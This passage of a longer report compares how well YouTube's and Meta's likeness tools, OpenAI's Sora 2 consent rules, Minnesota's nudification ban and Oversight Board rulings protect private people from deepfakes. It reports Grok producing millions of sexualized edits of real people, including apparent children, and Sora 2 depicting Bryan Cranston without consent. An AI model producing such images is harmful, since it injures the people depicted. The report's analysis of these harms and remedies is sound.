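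This order is consistent with the claim that protection favors people with a large verified media footprint. There is also a reasonable case for it, since YouTube still calls the tool experimental, people with large audiences are frequent targets, and a fault does less damage in a small trial than in a tool open to everyone. Still, adults with no audience did not get access to the scan until seven months after the first Partner Program members did.

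Since May, people have not needed a large presence to enroll. Android Authority (2026) reported that YouTube would treat virtually any eligible user as a creator, and a company spokesperson told The Verge that anybody could use the tool. Someone who has never uploaded anything can open a channel to enroll. In April, YouTube had extended the tool to celebrities and the companies that represent them, which Android Authority described as a possible end to celebrity deepfakes on the platform, but the May change was much more important for private individuals.

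### Protection for voices

Access to voice matching is less equal. In September 2026, YouTube announced that it would add the speaking voice to likeness detection later in the year. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) reports that the addition is meant to make matches more accurate, and *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) calls it an additional layer. If the voice only supports a match that begins with the face, the tool could still miss a recording of the teacher's cloned voice over a picture of her school.

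The singing-voice tool does search for the voice itself, scanning YouTube for AI-generated content that imitates a participating artist, who can then ask for removal or leave it up (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). Artists cannot yet earn money from the matches (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). Recordings released in their own names give musicians about as clear a verified media footprint as a voice can have. They are the first group to get a YouTube tool designed to find a copied voice, and an amateur singer with no releases or label may find it hard to join them. The teacher can report a cloned voice by hand if she hears about it.

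### Who is still outside

Minors cannot enroll, and YouTube does not offer the tool in some countries. Adults need an ID that YouTube accepts, and the name on it must match their Google payment profile, so someone who has changed her name may fail the check until she updates her records. On a shared account, the first member to complete Google's payment verification ties the account to their name, and other members then fail the check. YouTube's solution is to add each person to the channel as a manager with their own Google account. Someone who doesn't want to run a channel could also enroll this way if a relative who has one made her a manager.

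YouTube also announced in September that people would be able to enroll by phone, which should help those who don't own a computer. A 15-year-old still can't get the scan, and although YouTube accepts removal complaints from parents and guardians, someone first has to find the video. The lack of a scan is a larger gap for teenagers, whose classmates may be making the fakes, than the channel requirement is for adults.

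### How Meta checks suspected scam advertisements

Meta's software reviews every ad for signs of a scam. If an ad looks suspicious and seems to show a public figure whom scammers might exploit, the software compares the faces in it with that person's photos. Meta blocks the ad only if the face matches and the ad is a scam, according to its *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams*.

The system converts a public figure's current and past profile photos, along with other photos uploaded to their profile, into a template that Meta calls an embedding, and makes a new one every 12 months. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* advises people to have at least one photo that shows only them. Most public figures can easily meet this condition, but it favors those who use Facebook or Instagram. Keanu Reeves, who is not on social media, may have no profile photos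 for the system to use, despite his decades of films.

Meta decides who qualifies for this protection, so nobody has to upload an ID. When it widened the trial in late 2024, it enrolled public figures whom scammers had already exploited, notified them and let them opt out. In the EU and the UK, where Meta began sending notices in March 2025, public figures have to opt in. The program grew from about 50,000 people in that first large trial to nearly 500,000 by September 2025, the latest total in Meta's announcement. By then, Meta had also begun using face recognition against accounts that impersonate public figures in the EU, the UK and South Korea.

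Meta's main evidence of success is that user reports of celebrity scam ads fell by 22% in the first half of 2025. The figure measures reports as a share of ad impressions, the number of times users saw any ad. If impressions grew by 10%, for example, the number of reports fell by only about 14%. People also report only the scams they recognize, so more convincing deepfakes could reduce reports while deceiving more people. Meta introduced several measures against these ads at about the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to face matching alone. The figure also doesn't compare enrolled people with anyone else.

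Meta reported that, in testing, expanding face recognition more than doubled the volume of celebrity scam ads it could detect and remove. This suggests that face matching finds ads that other checks miss, but Meta did not publish the starting volume or estimate how many ads still got through.

In The Irish Times' *Playing ‘whack-a-mole’ with Meta over my fraudulent avatars* (2025), a Financial Times writer describes learning on March 11, 2025 that a deepfake of him was advertising an investment group on Instagram. Meta took down each ad his colleagues reported and later enrolled him in its face matching. He thought the problem was shrinking until a colleague searched Meta's public ad library and found more than 1,700 ads, bought by 10 fake accounts. The ads had reached over 970,000 users in the EU alone.

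His article appeared on May 1, only weeks after Meta began inviting public figures in the UK and the EU to enroll. Many of the ads may have run before he enrolled, so the matching did not necessarily fail. The case shows that even a victim whose employer has investigators and a contact at Meta may see little of the problem.

### What widening enrollment would cost

Every face recognition system sometimes takes one person for another. The expected number of such errors is

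false matches = faces scanned × people enrolled × false match rate

where the false match rate is the chance that comparing two different people produces a match. Neither company gives its rate in its explanations of these tools, so the numbers below are assumptions. Suppose that a platform scans 10 million faces in new videos each day and that its software wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons.

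| People enrolled | False matches per day | False matches per enrolled person | Chance that a scanned face falsely matches someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | One every 100 days | 1 in 20,000 |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | One every 100 days | 1 in 2,000 |
| 50 million | 500,000 | One every 100 days | About 1 in 20 |

The total grows in step with enrollment, but the number per enrolled person stays the same. The teacher would find a stranger on her review list about once every 100 days whether half a million or 50 million others had enrolled. The burden of expansion falls on people who appear in other people's videos, because each face is compared with more enrolled people. With 50 million enrolled, about one face in 20 would end up on the wrong person's review list. Most recipients would presumably recognize the mistake and ignore it. Some would file a complaint in error or in bad faith,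 and the platform would need more staff to handle the disputes.

Lower-quality matching increases false matches much faster than larger enrollment does. At one error per million comparisons, the teacher would be shown 10 strangers a day and would probably stop looking at the list. YouTube could require a closer match, but it would then miss more of the fakes in which her face is slightly wrong. The formula also uses a single average error rate, although sisters match each other more easily than strangers do, and software that is less accurate for some groups would give their members more false matches than the average implies.

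Meta has an easier problem because it scans only suspicious ads. If those contain 100,000 faces a day, the same error rate produces 50 false matches a day with 500,000 people enrolled. Letting 30 million people opt in would raise that to 3,000, and Meta would still have to judge each matched ad to be a scam before blocking it. If Meta instead enrolled three billion users automatically, each face would match an average of three wrong people, so a match would be very weak evidence of who was in the ad. Although false matches are a good reason not to enroll everyone, they are a weak reason to refuse a private individual who asks to enroll.

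### The privacy case against enrolling everyone

A correct match can also do harm. YouTube's tool shows enrolled people real footage as well as fakes, so it works as a search for a person's face in new uploads. If every adult were enrolled, YouTube could find almost anyone who appeared in the background of a new video, such as at a protest or outside a clinic. The identity check keeps strangers from searching for someone else's face, but a controlling partner with editing rights on a shared channel could see the results.

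YouTube also keeps the template, the selfie video and the person's legal name for up to three years after they last signed in, unless they leave the program or delete their account. A leak would be hard to remedy because people can't change their faces as they would a password. People who have not enrolled have less say because YouTube scans them, including children, on the basis of "legitimate interests" under data protection law, whereas it relies on consent to process enrolled people's data.

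Companies can also find new uses for face recognition once they have it. Meta uses it to help people recover accounts and, in limited circumstances, to find content that breaks its rules on violent events or child sexual exploitation. Many people would support those uses, but each one makes the next easier to introduce. The Oversight Board cited privacy and surveillance concerns when it rejected face matching for all users.

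Both companies say they do not identify bystanders. YouTube says its system can recognize only enrolled people and that it immediately discards the data on any face that doesn't match one. Turning the tool off deletes the stored template, and YouTube does not train its generative AI on any of this data without consent. According to Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*, the company processes other people's faces only briefly, does not keep their embeddings and limits the number of images it checks.

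These limits are meaningful as long as enrollment is voluntary. If everyone were enrolled, they would offer little protection, because the companies would have hardly any bystanders' data to discard. The privacy argument is stronger against automatic enrollment than against a tool that any adult may join and leave, which YouTube has offered since May. Meta has not opened its ad matching to private individuals in the same way, though they might gain less from it because scammers usually want a face that viewers recognize.

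### Reporting by hand

Anyone can use YouTube's ordinary privacy complaint form, enrolled or not. The person depicted normally has to file the complaint, but Tech.co's *YouTube Now Lets You Report AI-Generated Videos That Look Like You* lists exceptions for children, vulnerable adults, people who have died, people without internet access and legal representatives. The uploader then has 48 hours to respond. When YouTube introduced the process, it promised to give the uploader only the video's address and the relevant moments, not the complainant's name.

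The form is free and requires no selfie video, but the complainant has to know where the fake video is. A celebrity's followers often find it for her. Emily Schuman, who writes the lifestyle blog Cupcakes and Cashmere and has more than 500,000 Instagram followers, learned from her followers that her face was in a weight-loss drug advertisement for a telehealth company she had never heard of. The advertisement used an old selfie, altered so that she appeared to hold a vial of the drug. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026) retells her story from a Guardian article of September 12, 2026.

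Schuman and her manager reported the ad to Meta and had to press for weeks before it came down. A second fake, for a cosmetics brand, was still circulating when the Guardian article appeared, and other AI-made images of her were promoting a blood testing company on TikTok. It is unclear whether Meta had enrolled her in its face matching. Even if it had, a match might not have been enough, because Meta's system blocks an ad only when it is a scam, and an ad for a real product could misuse her face without being one.

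Schuman is hardly a private individual. She had help from followers who noticed the fake, a manager who chased Meta and, eventually, a national newspaper. Her large audience did not get her a quick removal, which is evidence against a simple link between footprint and protection. But the teacher would have none of that help, and might not have anyone to tell her about the ad.

### Paying someone to look

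Private monitoring firms offer searches that can cover several sites, whereas YouTube's and Meta's tools each search only their own company's platforms. Keanu Reeves, for example, pays Loti AI a monthly fee that covers about 110 takedown requests a day.

Such a bill can be good value for someone whom scammers impersonate constantly. If Reeves paid a hypothetical $3,000 a month, each request would have cost him about 90 cents. A teacher who paid the same amount to remove three fakes in a year would spend $12,000 on each. Reeves's bill is a poor guide to what a firm would charge her for a smaller service, but any monthly fee is harder to justify for a person who may never need a removal. Like insurance, she would have to buy the service before knowing whether anyone would target her.

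A paying customer still depends on the platform's decision. YouTube won't accept privacy complaints on behalf of coworkers or employees, and PPC Land reports that to act for a client, an agency must be the client's formal legal representative or have a role on their channel. The firm can find the video sooner and complete the paperwork, but its request goes through the same review, with the same exception for parody.

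## Sora 2 and Grok: whom AI generators depict and who can stop them

Takedown firms and matching tools act after somebody has made a fake, but the company that runs an AI generator can refuse to make one. Whether its refusal helps a private individual depends largely on how users tell the generator whom to depict.

### Typed names and uploaded photos

Users can get an image generator to depict a real person by typing the person's name. Image generators learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures, and when a name appears often enough beside the same face, the model can produce that face on request. The company can block requests that contain certain names. This makes no difference to a chemistry teacher whose pupil types her name, because the model hasn't learned her face and will draw a stranger. The filter can protect celebrities, but it can miss an actor when the user types a character's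 name instead. When Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) sorted thousands of shared image models by whom they depict in *Deepfakes on Demand*, they had to allow for models named after a character, such as Walter White, instead of the actor, Bryan Cranston.

Users can also upload a photo, so the generator can depict someone it wasn't trained on. Private individuals are exposed mainly in this way, and a name filter can't help them because nobody has to type a name. The company could compare the uploaded face with the faces of enrolled people, but that would protect only those who had enrolled. It could also refuse certain edits of any real person, such as removing clothes. This would protect the woman in the photo without requiring her to have an ID, an account or a reputation, or even to know that the generator exists.

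### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. Its policy was that nobody's voice or likeness should appear without their permission. Users gave permission by uploading a "cameo", a short video of themselves (*OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App*, 2026). They could also make the cameo public so that other people could put them in videos, according to Appleosophy's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on its Sora AI Video Creation Tool*.

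Sora users enrolled to allow the use of their faces, whereas YouTube creators enroll to get protection. Everyone else was supposed to be protected by default, including people who had never heard of Sora, which on paper made the rule very good for private individuals.

Sora 2 produced videos with Bryan Cranston's face and voice although he had never opted in. He complained to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and on October 20, 2025, he and the union issued a joint statement with OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association. Combs reported in *OpenAI promises stronger protection on Sora 2 after Bryan Cranston complains* that OpenAI expressed regret for what it called "unintentional generations" and announced stronger guardrails against copying people who had not opted in. OpenAI also promised to handle complaints quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens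 Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. All the signatories backed the NO FAKES Act, a US bill against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness.

Very few people could have obtained that response. Cranston had a union that could negotiate with OpenAI within weeks of the launch, and one of the agencies that signed, Creative Artists Agency, had already arranged early access to YouTube's likeness detection for its clients. After users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. saying offensive things, his estate got OpenAI to pause all depictions of him and accept that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. The teacher could have complained only if she had found the video, and finding videos was hard even for Hollywood. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads SAG-AFTRA, said that rightsholders could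 not feasibly find every use of their material, MPR News (2025) reported.

Cranston's complaint may also have helped people without agents, because OpenAI's promise covered anyone who had not opted in. How much it helped depends on what OpenAI changed. Adding names to a list of blocked actors would protect only those actors. Blocking any real face without a matching cameo would also protect private individuals, such as teachers.

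The arrangement did not last long. OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026 and scheduled its API, the version for software developers, to end on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that OpenAI also decided against offering video generation in ChatGPT. A protection negotiated for one product ends with that product, so an actor who wants the same terms from another video generator has to ask for them again.

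### Three million images in eleven days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X. In December 2025 xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images. Someone who wanted a sexual fake had previously needed a separate tool to make it and another site to post it on. On X, Grok posted the altered picture directly into the conversation, often where the person depicted or her followers could see it.

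Two organizations counted the sexualized images Grok produced, using methods described in a New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The Times analyzed 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7, 2026. It used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify those as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that gives about 3 million sexualized images. CCDH also identified 101 sexualized images of apparent children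 in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000.

With a sample this large, chance barely affects the 65%. It matters more for the estimate for children, since a count of 101 could easily have been 80 or 120 in another sample, which would put the total anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Judgments about what is sexual and who looks under 18 probably add more uncertainty than sampling does. CCDH also did not assess consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, and one woman may appear in dozens of images, so 3 million is not a count of victims.

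X first responded on January 9 by limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced technical measures to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothing, and it also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. The subscription requirement may have discouraged casual users, but it did not protect a woman whose harasser was willing to pay. The clothing rule was more useful to her because it covered every real person, famous or not. But the rule applied to Grok on X, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing real people.

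### Whom Grok's users targeted after the restrictions

The best evidence on who was targeted comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a Delft University of Technology study of the weeks after these changes. X had refused to give the researchers access to its data, so they sampled Grok's public replies through ten accounts of their own. They collected about 2 million conversations between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and could analyze 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image.

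An AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations as ones in which Grok had fulfilled a request for intimate images of a real person. One researcher reviewed all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the full set. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the figure to 2.94%. The team used a single reviewer to limit how many people saw the material, so the total depends on one person's judgment of what is intimate.

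These figures show that Grok was still publicly sexualizing real people every week, despite a rule meant to prevent much of it. They don't show whether the January restrictions helped, because the researchers have no comparable data from before. The researchers also looked only at conversations in which Grok produced an image, so the figures exclude requests it refused outright. Many of the requests would get through a filter that checked only the text, because whether a change of outfit is abusive depends on the photo and the result.

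The researchers' AI model also sorted the people depicted by public role:

| Public role | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |

The 22.7% figure for private individuals is uncertain. When two researchers checked 200 of the targets, they found that the model had assigned the right role to only 52%. It mostly confused private individuals, content creators and "other" with one another, and these categories make up nearly two-thirds of the table. Fontana and colleagues regard 22.7% as a conservative estimate because some people in the other categories may be private. But the model could also have mistaken little-known streamers for private individuals, so the true share may be lower. Even half of 22.7% would mean that about one target in nine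 had no public role. The sample also leaves out private use of Grok, which someone making a fake of a colleague might prefer.

The cases involving famous people were also spread across many targets. Billie Eilish and Sydney Sweeney appeared most often, in 28 conversations each, and Musk was among the most frequent. Blocking every image of Eilish and Sweeney would have prevented at most 56 of the 1,526 cases. The requesters were much more concentrated, and nine users were responsible for about a fifth of the cases. Suspending their accounts would have prevented more than 300 cases, at least until they opened new ones, and would have protected both private individuals and celebrities.

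About 81% of the targets looked feminine and 19% masculine. The model labeled this correctly in 99.5% of the cases checked, so the gender split is much more reliable than the split by fame.

### Models made to depict one person

Grok runs on xAI's computers, where the company can block a request. Many other image generators are open models that people download and run themselves, so a built-in filter offers little protection. Users also adapt these models to depict a particular person and share the adapted versions online for anyone to download.

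By December 2024, users of the model-sharing site Civitai had posted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which had almost 15 million downloads. Hawkins and colleagues looked up the subjects of the 100 most downloaded and found that 97 models depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Forty-six were of people in film and television, 25 of musicians, 14 of adult performers and 13 of internet personalities. In a separate search of Civitai and another site, Hugging Face, they found 2,083 models of identifiable people, 96% of which depicted women.

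These searches rely on a celebrity tag or a recognizable name, so they are good at finding famous people but can't show what share of models depict private individuals. The tag was applied loosely, and one person with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some of the models needed only about 20 photos, and many private individuals have that many online.

Civitai users can also post bounties, which are offers of payment for custom work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 321 bounties for images or models of real people: 289 of women, 31 of men and one of a non-binary person. Only 24 were labeled "not safe for work." Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so users who wanted them had a reason to leave the label off, though some of the unlabeled requests may have been innocent. The bounties are therefore better evidence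 of whom users want to copy than of who ends up in sexual deepfakes.

| Source | What it counted | Women or feminine-presenting people |
|---|---|---|
| Fontana and colleagues | People sexualized by Grok in public posts | 81% |
| *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* | Bounties for real people, mostly not labeled sexual | 90% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Shared models of identifiable people | 96% |

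The percentages are not directly comparable, but they all suggest that gender is a major factor in who becomes a target, whether or not the person is famous. Neither Fontana and colleagues nor Hawkins and colleagues recorded the targets' sexuality or ethnicity, so their counts can't show whether, for example, gay men or Black women face a higher risk than others. Surveys can collect this information directly from victims, but they miss people who don't know that a fake exists. In written material given to Minnesota legislators, Mallory Jones described how a man had turned her Instagram photos into sexual deepfakes and posted them with her name. She did not find out for more than seven months.

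The sites that host these models could do more to stop them. Hugging Face's rules required the consent of anyone depicted, yet it hosted nearly 200 of the 2,083 models. Civitai banned sexual images of real people on its pages but did not explicitly ban models of people who had not consented, so a model could stay up as long as its sample pictures weren't sexual. Anyone could ask Civitai to remove their likeness, but only if they knew about the model. Civitai did enforce its rule against photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models designed to produce them. That suggests a hosting site can keep out a category of models without waiting for each person to complain.

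### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In June 2024 Jessica Guistolise learned that a man she had trusted for over 20 years had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and used it to make pornographic images and videos. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. One of those women, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt, partly because she was helping to identify and notify the others. Guistolise, Hurley and a third woman told their stories to a Minnesota House committee in February 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

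Guistolise had kept her photos private, as people advise, and her verified media footprint played no part in what happened to her. No face-matching program would have covered these women, and the man didn't need a generator that recognized their names. To protect them in advance, a rule would have had to stop the tool from undressing anyone.

Minnesota's legislature passed a ban on nudification technology with one vote against it, and the governor signed it on May 7, 2026. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes it as the first outright state ban, although Texas and California already had laws aimed at operators of nudification services. From August 1, anyone who controls a website, app or other software must not let users "nudify" a picture or video. The law defines this as showing an identifiable person's intimate body part that the original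 did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to the person depicted. The law exempts software that requires a human with substantial technical or artistic skill to direct the result, according to *Nudification technology*, a summary for legislators by Davis and Pampuch (2026).

According to the Minnesota House of Representatives, the person depicted can sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. The state's power to act matters for people who can't pay a lawyer. The definition does not mention consent, so a victim would not have to prove that she refused. Proving that was the obstacle for the woman in the Instagram case.

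That omission is one of xAI's objections. The company sued on July 27, 2026, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In its complaint, it calls the ban "content-based and vastly overinclusive" because it also covers consensual and non-sexual images, as MLex's *xAI sues Minnesota over state law barring deepfake nude images* (2026) reported. As one example, xAI cites an AI image President Trump posted of himself, the vice president, several cabinet members and an unknown woman in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial reflecting pool. xAI argues that the men's bare chests could count as intimate parts, according to News From The States. The company also calculated that 100,000 unlawful images could cost a business $50 billion in penalties, TechSpot reported.

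Minnesota's main reply is that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone may express. The distinction matters because American courts are much more skeptical of laws that restrict speech based on its content. The state also points out that xAI accepts the state's interest in preventing fake nudes of people who have not consented, and that the company's own rules already prohibit them. xAI has sued users whom it accuses of getting around its safeguards.

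The reflecting pool example exposes a problem with the definition. Political satire often puts powerful people in undignified situations, and a picture of a shirtless vice president has little in common with what happened to Guistolise. xAI's own rules don't settle the legal question, because a company may forbid lawful images that a state has to allow. But the example supports a narrower definition or an exception for satire more than it supports leaving undressing tools legal. It gives no reason to think that a realistic fake nude of a private woman has much value as speech.

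The courts have not yet resolved this. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4, when he found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited nearly three months to sue, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI pursues its case, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), so it doesn't show how the judges view the free-speech argument.

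If the law survives, its protection may still depend on where the user is. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines. That would stop a man in Minneapolis from using them on his neighbor's photo, but someone in Wisconsin could still use them on the same photo.

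## Three sexualized deepfake cases before Meta's Oversight Board

The removal of a sexual deepfake from Facebook or Instagram depends on Meta's rules and on whether anyone at the company looks at the post. The Oversight Board hears appeals from users who think Meta wrongly removed a post or left one up, and its ruling on that post binds the company. The Board can also recommend rule changes, which Meta must respond to but doesn't have to adopt.

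Three of the Oversight Board's cases concern sexualized AI images of women, none of whom the Board has named. Its *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) covers two public figures, one American and one Indian. The third woman is the private individual in the tight dress, whose friend took her case to the Board.

### What happened to each post

The American woman's image showed her nude and being groped. A user posted it to a Facebook group for AI creations, with her name in the caption, and Meta automatically removed it. Meta's experts had already removed an identical picture posted by someone else, under a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". Meta had then added that picture to a Media Matching Service bank, its hash-matching system for images that human reviewers have found to break the rules. The user who posted the second copy appealed, saying the aim was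 to entertain people, but the Board upheld the removal.

The image of the Indian woman showed her nude from behind, with her face visible. It appeared on an Instagram account that shared only AI-made or manipulated images of Indian women, alongside a similar picture of her in beachwear that was probably the source. A user reported it as pornography. Meta's system closed the report because nobody reviewed it within 48 hours, and closed the user's appeal for the same reason. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case, and admitted that leaving it up had been a mistake.

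Meta told the Board that its system could close any report this way, except those about child sexual abuse, if the software did not detect a high likelihood of a violation. That is a poor test for deepfakes, because a realistic fake nude can look like a picture that an adult chose to share.

Both women were public figures, but the Indian woman's image was not in the bank. Meta's internal teams generally have to approve each addition, since a mistaken entry could remove many legitimate posts. When the Board asked why the image was missing, Meta replied that press reports had shown the American woman's image to be circulating, and that it had no such reports about the Indian woman's. Meta added the Indian woman's image only after the Board's questions drew its attention to it.

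The day after the video of the private woman was posted, Meta's software flagged it as potentially harmful and likely to spread. Neither that flag nor later reports from her friend and another user led to human review. The Oversight Board ordered the video's removal on June 23, 2026, about nine months after it appeared.

| | American public figure | Indian public figure | Private individual |
|---|---|---|---|
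| Content | Nude, being groped | Nude from behind | Tight dress, underwear visible in a few frames |
| Platform | Facebook | Instagram | Instagram |
| Meta's first response | Automatic removal | Report and appeal closed unreviewed | Two reports and an appeal left unreviewed |
| Who went to the Board | The user who posted it | A user who reported it | Her friend |
| Meta's position once the Board was involved | Removal was correct | Leaving it up was a mistake | No violation, but adults only |
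| The Board's decision | Keep it down | Take it down | Take it down |

The outcomes were worse for the women who were less known to Meta, which fits the claim that fame brings protection. But three cases can't show how much of the difference is due to fame. The private woman's video was much less explicit than the two images, and Meta revised its rules between the decisions. The American image had also been posted before, and the Board does not report how long the first copy stayed up.

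A victim's country may matter as much as her fame. According to *Meta Oversight Board Announces Plans to Rule on Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (Williams, 2024), Helle Thorning-Schmidt, then a co-chair of the Board, said it had deliberately paired an American case with an Indian one because Meta moderates some markets and languages better than others. The cases don't show how often reports of fakes of private women fail, because the Board chooses difficult cases and people have little reason to appeal when Meta promptly removes a fake after one report.

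They are more useful for showing how Meta reaches its decisions, because the company had to explain itself to the Board.

### Meta's three conditions

Under Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy, an image counts as NCII only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is non-commercial and someone produced it in a private setting.
2. The person in it is nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity, or in a sexually suggestive pose. AI-made images count.
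3. At least one accepted signal indicates that the person did not consent to its being shared.

The accepted signals are a vengeful context, an independent source such as the police or the press, and a report from the person in the image or from someone with the same name.

The first condition is hard to apply to deepfakes because nobody filmed the scene anywhere. It is also stricter than in 2024, when an image had to be non-commercial *or* come from a private setting. Now it has to meet both requirements. The Board had recommended dropping this condition for AI-made sexual images. In the 2026 case, it judged the video by how it looked and decided that it seemed to show a private setting. Under that approach, a deepfake set on a crowded beach might not meet the condition.

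Meta agreed that the woman counted as nearly nude under this policy because she was wearing what looked like lingerie or sleepwear. It told the Board it would have removed the video if she had reported it herself.

The Oversight Board objected that Meta had relied solely on the lack of a report from the woman to doubt that she was "a real person." This reasoning is much harder on private individuals than on celebrities. A reviewer who recognizes a film star knows that she exists, but a convincing deepfake of an unknown woman may look just like a picture of someone the software invented. According to the woman's friend, the same user kept making sexualized content with her image.

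The rule that covered both public figures requires no report from anyone depicted, famous or not, because Meta presumes that "derogatory sexualized photoshop" is unwanted. However, Meta defines near nudity more narrowly under that rule. The private woman was not undressed enough to meet the definition, and Meta did not consider her poses sexually suggestive. Her video therefore fell outside that rule, and it lacked the signal needed for the rule that covers milder images.

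If the video had shown her fully nude, Meta's written rules would not have required her to report it. This is some evidence that the rules themselves do not favor famous people. Meta also says its signals of non-consent apply equally to public figures and everyone else.

### Why the signals rarely reach private individuals

A rule that applies to everyone can still favor people who can more easily get the evidence it requires. Newspapers may report a leak of a singer's private photos, but they have little reason to cover an Instagram video of a woman their readers have never heard of, and she might not want them to. WITNESS, a human rights organization that works on video and technology, argued in a submission on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) that Meta cannot treat a lack of press coverage as evidence of consent.

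Anyone can in principle go to the police, but the victim has to file a separate complaint and then depend on the authorities to act on it. The Oversight Board's 2024 decision cites the Indian organization Breakthrough Trust, which says that women who go to the police or the courts are often asked why they put pictures of themselves online, even when the images are deepfakes. Organizations that represent victims can also report to Meta, but the Board expects them to handle only a limited share of cases and doubts that they are enough for someone facing this abuse for the first time.

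The remaining option was a report from the woman herself, but she had closed her account. The Board presumes she did so because of the sexualized content the user was making from her image. People without an active account can't easily check what is on Instagram or use its ordinary reporting buttons. Meta had a form with a category for deepfake intimate imagery, but at the time of the Board's decision only residents of Texas and Florida could use it. The Board lists the case's locations as Colombia, Mexico and Peru. The woman could have opened a new account to report the video, but that would have meant returning to the platform she had left.

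Meta points to StopNCII as an alternative to reporting every post. But to use it, she would have needed a copy of the video, perhaps from her friend, and a copy of each new one the user made.

Even a report from the person depicted may get no human review. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, a Scottish councillor reported a deepfake that showed her excusing rape by refugees. She appealed when it stayed up, but no human reviewed the report or the appeal. The video was not sexual, so the signals for NCII did not apply, but the case suggests that a human might not have reviewed the private woman's report either.

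The councillor's status as a public figure also counted against her, as the Board found that Meta's bullying rules protect public figures less than private individuals and did not require the video's removal. In September 2026 it ordered the video taken down as hate speech against refugees, under a rule that was not meant to protect her. Local politicians get the weaker protection given to public figures, although the Board noted that they often lack the resources to respond to deepfakes.

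The extra protection for private adults also has limits. One of Meta's bullying rules prohibits "unwanted manipulated imagery" of them, but Meta decided the rule did not cover the faked interview with the women's health volunteer because it does not extend to misrepresenting what someone did. The Board overturned that decision too.

### False reports, and who could speak for the victim

Meta has some reason to worry about false claims made in a victim's name. A disapproving relative, for example, could get a woman's own lingerie photos removed by claiming on her behalf that they are deepfakes. In its reply to the Oversight Board, Meta adds that people may share AI images of themselves in an affirming way. It argues that in such cases, hiding the images from users under 18 is more proportionate than removing them.

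The Board shares some of this concern. In 2024 it considered asking Meta to presume that all intimate images are non-consensual, but rejected the idea because it would lead Meta to remove too much legitimate content and its automated tools could not apply the presumption.

Its 2026 proposal is narrower. Context showing that an image is an AI-made sexualized impersonation of a real person would count as a signal of non-consent. Meta's reviewers would look for that context in the caption, page title, comments and reports. If the user disclosed that AI made the image and nothing pointed to a real person, reviewers could conclude that it didn't depict one.

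This largely answers Meta's example, because a woman who posts an AI image of herself is not impersonating anyone. Reviewers could still mistake her post for an impersonation, or miss a real victim whose harasser left no clues. But Meta already accepts the risk of such mistakes when it presumes that more explicit fakes are unwanted.

The Board also asked Meta to let users designate "connected accounts", such as those of friends or relatives, that could report NCII on their behalf. Because the user would have authorized these accounts, Meta would not have to guess whether a stranger's claim was genuine. Users would also be spared searching for and looking at sexual fakes of themselves.

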